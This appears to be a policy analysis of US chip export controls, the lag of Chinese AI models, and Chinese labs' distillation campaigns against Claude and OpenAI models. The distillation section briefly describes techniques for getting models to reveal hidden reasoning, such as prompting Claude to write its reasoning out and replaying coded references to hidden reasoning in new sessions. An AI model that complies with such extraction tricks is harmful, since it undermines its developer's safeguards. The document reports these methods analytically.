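To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of tasks, saves the answers, and trains another model to reproduce them. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when rivals distil their models without permission, often through fake accounts.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves a trailing lab both money and compute. Without it, the lab has to pay experts to write good examples or have its own model attempt each problem many times until some attempts succeed. A stronger model can supply many such examples within days.

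The most useful output is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student model how to reach that answer. American companies therefore hide much of this text or show only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways around this. Each of Alibaba's requests included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. When Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning, it returns a coded reference that lets the conversation continue later. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into text.

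Chinese labs also used Claude to help train their models. Z.ai and Xiaomi had it grade their models' answers and prepare training data. Alibaba used it to help build environments for training its models on tasks.

### The accusations

In September 2026 Anthropic published counts of the exchanges it linked to five Chinese companies. An exchange is one request and Claude's reply.

| Company | Period | Exchanges |
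|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 0.4 million |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, but the periods differ. DeepSeek's rate of about 860,000 a day was more than three times Moonshot's and about half of Alibaba's. The numbers had also grown quickly since February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of 16 million exchanges in all. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million of those to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude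 distillation*.

These counts are a poor measure of how much the companies learned. Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests, apparently without telling those customers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the replies for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

The companies benefited mainly from access to the results of much larger training runs, and gained little from the American chip time itself. If the exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, all 190 million would have taken about 1.2 million chip-hours at the rate ChinaTalk assumes, less than half of what DeepSeek reported for training V3.

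OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated the company's models into revealing hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

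American security agencies make the strongest claim about distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it the "critical core" of Chinese companies' model development. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, and do not estimate how much distillation improved the models. Some of their details are also hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

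eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Moonshot representative said that K3's improvement came mainly from original changes to its architecture, not from distilling existing models. That could be true even if Moonshot also used distillation, because a better architecture helps a model learn more from its training data, which could still include Claude's answers.

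### How much distillation contributes

Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation has improved Chinese models. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the answer. Ho thinks a roughly threefold saving in compute is possible. At current growth rates, that would shorten the lag by three to five months, which is at least as long as the whole lag Raschka measured for K3.

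The timing limits how much distillation could have helped K3. The security agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3. That was too late for pre-training, though it may have left enough time for the later stages of training, since DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took less than two weeks. The campaign OpenAI described began even closer to K3's release, so it could have helped K3.1 Pro more than K3.

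佘 argues that K3.1 Pro is the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is a reasonable argument against a claim this strong, but Moonshot could still train on answers it had collected earlier, and one of Anthropic's new protections applied only to new accounts. 佘 also acknowledges that Chinese labs released no flagship models for about two months after K3, and that many people blamed the new defences.

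The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. A model cannot learn to write attacks from the outputs of a model that refuses to write them, and Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable because of the model's safeguards. But CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, whereas this explanation predicts a larger lag in cybersecurity.

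On this evidence, distillation has probably shortened the lag, perhaps by months, but is unlikely to explain most of what Chinese labs can do, because they had to design and pre-train large models before Claude's answers could improve them.

### When the follower learns from the leader

If Chinese progress depends partly on American outputs, the lag should be hard to eliminate. A follower has to wait for a new American model, collect its answers, train on them and test the result. It can stay a few months behind for years without taking the lead. A laboratory could overcome this limit by learning from several models and adding its own reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro did score higher than Fable 5.1 on one index.

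If Chinese developers depend on American models, the lag would also be a poor forecast of what China could do alone. When American laboratories speed up, Chinese developers get better models to learn from, so both sides can accelerate while the lag stays the same. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers might catch up and then slow down sharply.

A short lag could then occur despite a severe chip shortage, because distillation would make up for some of the missing compute. Denying China chips would not be enough to produce a long lead. American companies would also have to prevent distillation or keep their best models private. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. But a company that keeps a model private gives up revenue that could pay for more chips.

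Distillation of public models is hard to stop. Proxy services that give Chinese users access to Claude also record the conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such records. A laboratory can therefore train on Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop this trade.

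### What the lag can show about cause

A lag depends on compute, talent, money, distillation and release dates, so the same figure can have very different causes. Epoch's series begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls on AI chips, so it can't be used to tell whether the lag was shorter or longer before them. The lag narrowed from 14 months in May 2024 to about four in early 2025, perhaps because China started late and copied a known method.

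Small changes in the lag are also hard to measure. Between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November, the best American score on Epoch's index rose by about one point a month. DeepSeek V3.2's score was uncertain by about three points in either direction, equivalent to roughly three months of American progress.

The lag in months can shrink without Chinese models getting closer in ability. In December 2025, the best Chinese model trailed Gemini 3 Pro by about nine points on Epoch AI's index and was about eight months behind. Since January 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points but only four months, according to Epoch. The two comparisons cover slightly different groups of models, but they suggest that the gap in points hardly changed. The leaders were improving about twice as fast, so they covered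 the same gap in half the time.

The compute gap has widened, according to Epoch's counts, but the lag has not grown with it. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June 2026, and Raschka's fell from four months for R1 to two for K3.1 Pro. This is evidence that a widening compute gap does not quickly produce a widening lag.

The record since 2023 does not show that compute makes no difference. By the lag formula, somewhat slower growth in Chinese training compute would lengthen the lag by only about a month a year. The record is too short and noisy to rule out an effect of that size, which a single release like K3.1 Pro could easily hide.

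## What happened when chip supply changed, 2022 to mid-2026

China's chip supply has changed abruptly several times since 2022, and these changes can help separate the effect of compute from the other reasons Chinese models lag. If shortages slow Chinese laboratories, their models should fall further behind after a cut in supply and regain ground after the rules loosen. The comparison is rough because supply changes take time to affect models, Chinese companies find other chips, and Beijing has turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell.

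### The delay between a sale and a model

Newly bought chips take months to contribute to a released model. The buyer first has to install them, which Cottier and Bye assumed takes four months for Huawei's chips. Researchers then run experiments and train, refine and release the model. DeepSeek V3's main training run took just under two months, but Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and puts the economic limit on their length at around nine months. Allowing a few months for experiments, the first models to benefit from a purchase would appear roughly nine to 18 months later.

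Laboratories also keep the chips they owned before a ban, and those chips stay useful for years. According to IFP, developers have trained leading models on each generation for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

Even a complete ban on chip purchases lasting a year could be hard to spot in the lag that Epoch AI measured, and none of the actual rule changes came close to that. Suppose a laboratory's chips last four years and its purchases would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, like worldwide sales. If it can buy nothing for a year, it ends that year with about 38 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. By the lag formula, with training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, that adds a little over four months to its lag. The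 measured lag has varied by more than that since 2023, between four and 14 months.

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule did not reduce how much compute China could buy legally. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that American officials knew the rule would stop Nvidia from shipping the A100 and the coming H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-equivalents with slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States banned those too in October 2023. Together they come to about 155,000 H100 equivalents, two and a half times the compute of all the A100s China bought in the two years before the controls, although ChinaTalk's figure for those years is less certain.

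The H800s arrived quickly. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says they were on the market for nearly seven months, which implies sales of about 17,000 a month.

Chinese models trailed American ones by 14 months in May 2024, seven months after the October 2023 ban on the H800, but by only about four months in early 2025. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears, because the models that narrowed the lag relied heavily on chips from before the ban. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites several sources who believe DeepSeek used them again for V4, together with Huawei's 910C. V4 came out in April 2026, two and a half years after the ban.

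The long lag in 2024 may also reflect China's late start. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the first controls, so Chinese companies would probably have trailed far behind at first under any export rules.

For a year, the rule denied Chinese companies fast connections between chips and not much else, so this episode provides little evidence about what happens when China can't get chips.

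### The H20

After October 2023, the main chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China was the H20, which had a slow processor but fast memory. The table compares Nvidia's legal sales under each set of rules, using ChinaTalk's estimates.

| Period | Main chips | Number sold | H100e | H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 2,600 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 | 12,900 |
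| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 12,400 |

The 2023 rule held the total arithmetic speed of the chips China legally bought almost level. China's share still fell, because worldwide sales were growing fast. China also needed about seven H20s to match the speed of each H800 it might have bought, and having to use more, slower chips makes large training runs harder.

Training on weaker chips was harder but still possible. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a case study, describes how Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, and argues that better training software can overcome export limits based on hardware performance. Tencent had also used the more powerful A100 in earlier research, so its engineers did not have to learn everything on weaker chips.

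The United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock because of the new licensing requirement, a sign that the ban stopped real orders.

Some buyers probably turned to smugglers. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling rises from 140,000 H100e in 2024 to 312,000 in 2025, an increase larger than the roughly 100,000 H100e of H20s that China would have bought in the rest of 2025 at the earlier rate. But the increase is poor evidence of a reaction to the ban, because ChinaTalk built the ban's expected effect into its simulation. Smugglers also had better chips to offer in 2025, when Nvidia was shipping Blackwells in large numbers. The extra smuggled chips would have replaced only about a fifth of the missing H20s' memory bandwidth, so companies that wanted to serve more users were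 still worse off.

The Trump administration allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025. This could have shown what happens when supply returns, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip and blocked imports. Any shortage of H20s in China after that was at least partly Beijing's choice.

Chinese models went from about four months behind in early 2025 to eight months behind in December, as supporters of the controls might have predicted. But the H20 ban is unlikely to be the main reason. If new chips take nine to 18 months to affect model releases, the models released in December would have depended mostly on chips bought before the April ban. The H20 was also better suited to running models than to training them.

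Any effect of losing the H20 should therefore appear in how Chinese companies run their models, and that did change. Eye on China reports that DeepSeek and Huawei worked together before V4's launch to make it run well on the Ascend 950, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted to the model on the day it came out. Losing the H20 gave DeepSeek a reason to do this work, but so did Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips, and the effects of the two cannot be separated.

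### The H200

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China made a much bigger change possible, because the chip has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, about 9 percent of the computing power he expected the company to produce, China would gain more compute that year than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then in operation.

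The comparison with Chinese production holds up well. Three million H200s equal 3 million H100e, slightly more than ChinaTalk found available to all Chinese companies in early 2026 and nearly three times what all Chinese chipmakers were likely to produce that year. But McGuire had assumed the number of H200s, and his figure turned out to be far too high.

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. Each purchase also needed permission from China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In mid-July an American trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the following weeks. Their American licences reportedly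 allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to sources cited in the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

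Kress did say that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it reported in data-centre revenue. Prices in China's unofficial market give a rough idea of how many chips this was. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan there in late 2025, or just under $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, or 2 percent of the number in McGuire's scenario. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth more than $20 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of it as sold.

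Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they got. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an H200 server had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, and sellers were asking over 20 million for a Blackwell server. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. Those orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices, considerably more than the estimated value of all the H200s in Hong Kong. A lack of money or demand therefore does not explain why the H200s stayed in Hong Kong.

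It is too early to tell how the delivered H200s will affect Chinese models. Chips that arrived in August 2026 would probably not affect a new model until the spring of 2027 or later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 before the August deliveries and K3.1 Pro about two months after them, so neither model's results can be credited to the American decision to allow the H200. An addition of 10,000 H200s is also modest for a large company, equal to about an eighth of the compute at Horinger.

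### Why Beijing kept the chips out

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more than half as much compute as all the AI chips that Chinese companies were likely to make in 2026. The Chinese government's decision to turn them away is surprising, because China's leading laboratories complain of shortages.

McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get Washington to approve better chips. He thought it much less likely that officials had refused it because they did not realise how far Chinese production fell short of demand. Washington then approved a better chip, the H200, which fits the idea of a tactic, but Beijing restricted that too. It may have been holding out for Blackwells, or for the high-bandwidth memory it had already asked for in trade talks. If so, it was giving up a lot to bargain, because the H200 came out in 2024 and, if it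 follows the usual four-year pattern, each year in a warehouse uses up a quarter of its life as a chip for training leading models.

Beijing's desire to protect Chinese chipmakers better explains which chips it let in. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This policy lets in Nvidia's chips for training, which Huawei's chips do worst, and steers inference, which Chinese chips can already handle, to Chinese suppliers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) had concluded in February that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's drive to replace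 American chips.

Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so keeping Nvidia out wins it few extra sales now. Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho said buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*). The benefit to Huawei would come later, because companies that expect to depend on its Ascend chips have a reason to adapt their software to them, and a large supply of Nvidia's H200s would weaken that reason. Beijing also had grounds to doubt that H200 supply would last, since Washington had blocked the H20 and allowed it again within three months.

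The refusal could also mean that China's leaders do not think compute will decide the AI race. They probably do not consider advanced chips unimportant, since they made an exception for training. More plausibly, they consider a delay of a year or two less harmful than long-term dependence on American suppliers, which would make sense if they expect AI to change economies only over decades.

Refusing imports also hurt China less than it appeared to, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, at least until the American rule of November 2026 made renting harder. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supplied about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies.

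The record best supports the view that Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and feared depending on American chips, though it may also have hoped for concessions. Its restrictions kept out about ten times as many H200s as Nvidia appears to have sold to China in the quarter to October. In 2026, American export controls were no longer the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. American rules still kept out Blackwells, HBM and the best chipmaking machines, so the H200 episode cannot show what would happen if Washington lifted all its controls.

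### Studies of cause and effect

Economists usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing people or companies it affected with similar ones it did not. This is difficult for the chip controls, which apply to every laboratory in China at once. Some earlier American export controls on China were easier to study because officials listed 77 categories of goods and then dropped 18, which let economists compare the goods that stayed on the list with those that came off.

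Research on sanctions against individual Chinese companies has found that the targeted companies later produce fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they work less with American inventors. This finding is hard to apply to AI laboratories, whose main complaint is a lack of hardware.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses a large database of company accounts to compare Chinese firms that became subject to export controls with firms that did not, before and after the change. It measures financial performance, which is a poor guide to AI capability. A company can lose money because it is spending heavily on better models, and a chipmaker such as Huawei can gain customers because of controls that hurt its suppliers.

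The study by Jin and colleagues comes closer to the question, but it measures how often developers copied software, not how good Chinese models were. It also looks at the five weeks before and after each policy event, and some of these periods overlap. Early September 2022 counts as both after the CHIPS Act and before the October chip controls. If developers were still reacting to the CHIPS Act then, the baseline for the October controls would be too high and the study would understate the response to them.

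A more direct test would compare Chinese labs that had different numbers of chips when a ban began. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s before the first controls. If the controls slow labs down, those that started with few chips should have fallen further behind DeepSeek over the next few years, and the gap should have narrowed as the old chips became obsolete. Researchers would need to know which lab had which chips and when, and Chinese companies have had good reasons to keep that secret.

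## What followed the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The US government announced a rule cutting off rentals of compute on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Some Chinese laboratories rely on rented compute much more than others, so the rule could help show how much chips matter. By early December several Chinese companies had warned of delays, but it was too soon to see any effect on the quality of their models.

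### What the rule requires

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the site will provide a significant volume of compute to a company headquartered in China or to a foreign subsidiary of such a company. Officials will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial in Moolenaar's SCALE Act.

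According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. DeepSeek could have run the reinforcement learning for R1, which used 512 H800s, without reaching the threshold. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 had a combined TPP almost three times as high as the threshold.

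The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That could help it serve customers or run small experiments, but not train a leading model.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. ByteDance uses them on TikTok, so the exemption could protect some of its overseas computing capacity. The exemption may be hard to police because many of the same chips can also train language models, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were being used for.

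Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one risk losing future access to American chips. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Oracle could keep sending chips to its own site in Johor. Under the main provision, however, it would still need a licence to provide ByteDance with more than the threshold amount to train language models there.

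### A rule already in preparation

The rule came just after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following news of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former senior executive of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites a New York Times report that American officials suspected she was a Chinese spy, recruited partly to persuade Nvidia to make its best chips more available to Chinese companies. PBS News reports that Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

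*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but officials had been working on the idea for some time. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) had reported that the administration might share a draft with industry as early as September. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

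The legal problem was much older. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to export advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

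In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address the problem more directly by giving BIS power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that many people saw a gap in the bureau's existing powers. The November rule works around that gap by controlling the movement and use of the chips. This may leave it open to challenge where the chips were already abroad. Morrison Foerster describes some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments as contestable.

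Moolenaar welcomed the rule when the Senate had not yet passed the bill. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI, but he did not estimate by how much.

The rule took effect three days after it was announced, but Chinese companies had some warning. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from 12 November that Chinese companies were already scrambling for capacity overseas. If some of them rented extra chips in anticipation, they may have had more compute than usual when enforcement began, which would hide part of the rule's impact for a while.

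### What companies have reported

Chinese companies had a lot of compute at stake. Hutong Research estimates that they rented about 30 percent of their AI compute abroad, and ChinaTalk's count in April implied 36 percent.

Tencent gave the clearest warning. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said everyone would have less access to advanced compute, whenever they had started leasing it, which suggests he expected Tencent to lose existing capacity as well as future growth. He also said the rule would probably affect training timelines for Tencent's next models.

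Lau's warning came to sound more certain as others repeated it. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast, reports that Tencent said its next model would be delayed. In accounts closer to the earnings call, Lau said the schedule would probably be affected but did not say by how much.

Alibaba was more cautious. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres, and Alibaba said it was still assessing the consequences. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Alibaba had been expanding quickly before the rule, raising its capital spending by 60 percent in the previous quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

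The report about Z.ai is the most specific and the weakest. According to EconoTimes, the broadcast cited other reporting that Z.ai had delayed its next model because of the latest restrictions. This account appeared eight days after the rule took effect. Most of the training for a model close to release in November would have happened earlier, and any data centre that Z.ai was renting from had until February to get a licence. The rule could still have caused the delay if a supplier cut Z.ai off early, or if Z.ai postponed the launch because it was no longer sure it would have enough chips to serve customers. Ordinary technical problems could also have caused it.

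There is firmer evidence that the building of new data centres has been disrupted. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. The loan would pay for at most 12,000 B300s at about $40,000 each, or 30,000 H100e. That is about 3 percent of the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's count, so the pause is a small loss by itself. However, other lenders presumably face the same uncertainty.

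Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst, said at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. He did not say that all those customers were serving Chinese companies. Some of the suspensions may result from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours, which also applies to local companies with no Chinese clients.

*The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) mentions DeepSeek's limits on free users alongside the rule. Users reported those limits on 16 November, the day of the announcement, so the rule is unlikely to have caused them.

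### Competition for chips inside China

Companies that lose rented chips will look for replacements at home, where supply is already tight. Ho cited DeepSeek's wait of more than a year for the latest chips and said SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity. SMIC also makes phone chips, so its capacity figure is only a rough guide to the supply of AI chips, but the company probably has few idle production lines to turn over to Huawei. The rule will therefore raise demand for Chinese chips well before it can raise their supply.

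Ho expects fierce competition for what is available. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will do best because they invested early in data centres at home, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax will have to rent from their rivals. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research who appeared in the Bloomberg broadcast, also expects the specialist AI laboratories to suffer most.

The two analysts differ somewhat on DeepSeek. Sun considers it better placed than other laboratories because it designs its software and hardware systems to save compute and already uses Huawei chips for some of its work. DeepSeek can use these chips more easily than most companies, but it still has to get them, and Ho's example of the year-long wait shows how slow that can be.

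### How much delay to expect

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how far losing rented chips could set back Chinese models. Suppose, as before, that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If a laboratory permanently loses a share of its training compute but the remainder then grows at the usual rate, its lag behind the American leaders lengthens as follows.

| Share of training compute lost | Added lag |
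|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.6 months |
| 50 percent | 3 months |
| Two-thirds | 5 months |
| 90 percent | 10 months |

The top row shows what China as a whole would face if it lost all the compute it rents abroad and rented chips were no better than its other chips. The effect on training could be larger, because rented chips include Blackwells that Chinese companies cannot legally import. If rented chips supplied half of China's compute suitable for training leading models, losing them would add about three months to its lag.

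Waiting would not change the average much. ABC News reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow quickly in 2027 but still make up only about a third of China's total at the end of that year. Losing a third adds just under two months. But the formula assumes that a laboratory's remaining compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which is optimistic for a company waiting for Huawei's chips. Each year of slower growth would add to the delay.

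A large effect is therefore most likely at individual companies. A start-up that trained almost entirely on rented Blackwells could fall most of a year behind, while one with its own data centres in China might hardly be delayed. Lau may be right that the rule sets everyone back, but it probably does so unequally.

Ho expects Chinese companies to develop and release models "significantly" more slowly, with the effect growing over the following months. That is plausible for companies that depend on rentals. But most measures of the lag track the best Chinese model at any given time, and one well-supplied laboratory would be enough to keep that lag short. The effect on those measures could therefore be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

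### The crackdown on distillation

American AI companies were making distillation harder at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and AI companies as clamping down together on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. This makes it hard to attribute any slowdown to chips.

These defences could have at least as large an effect as the rule. If distillation saves a laboratory about two-thirds of the compute it would otherwise need, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks possible, stopping distillation completely would add about five months to the lag, as much as losing two-thirds of the laboratory's training compute would in the table above. Nobody expects the defences to work that well, but removing even part of the benefit could delay Chinese models by as much as the loss of every rented chip.

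The crackdown also began before the rule, and many people blamed it for the lull in Chinese flagship releases after Kimi K3. The rule can't have caused a slowdown that started before November, and if that slowdown continues into 2027, its original cause may still be responsible.

Comparing companies could help separate the effect of limited chip supply from that of the defences against distillation. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba exchanged far more messages with Claude than any other Chinese company did, but Ho of Maybank considers it one of the best supplied with domestic hardware. If chips are the main problem, Alibaba should fall behind less than Moonshot and MiniMax. If the defences matter more, Alibaba should fall behind too. Moonshot is less informative because it is exposed to both. The test is imperfect, since the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned,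 and Alibaba may slow down simply because it has to adapt its training to different chips.

Other changes to the chip supply also overlap with the rule. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in the same week, which ABC News links to a tougher attitude at the company after Huang's departure. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, notes that Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. Closer checks on buyers could reduce Chinese access to chips even where the new rule does not apply. Any resulting delay would still be evidence that chips matter, but attributing it to the data-centre rule would overstate the rule's effect.

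The companies also have reasons to emphasise the rule. Executives can blame it for a late model or a smaller expansion plan, and anyone who wants BIS to soften it may stress its harm before the comment period ends in January 2027. Lau's and Wu's statements still deserve more weight than anonymous accounts, because both men spoke on the record to investors who can hold them to what they said. But they were forecasting, and neither gave figures that would let outsiders check how much compute his company had lost.

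### Substitutes and ways around the rule

Several analysts expect the rule to hurt China soon but strengthen its chip industry later. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said China had learned that it cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

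Alibaba has already said it will rely on Chinese-made chips to train its next generation of models, according to EconoTimes. It has an advantage because it designs its own chips, including the new Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive in September called the most powerful AI chip in China. Meituan's LongCat had shown that a large model can be trained on domestic hardware. Alibaba's attempt will be a better test of the compute-gap argument because Alibaba competes much closer to the frontier than Meituan does.

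But replacing Nvidia's chips takes many Chinese ones. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends for each GB300 in training, replacing the 12,000 chips that ByteDance's loan might have bought would take roughly 100,000 Ascends. That is about a third of the 950DTs that Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese chips can more easily replace Nvidia's for running models, so companies may move that work to them and save their Nvidia hardware for training.

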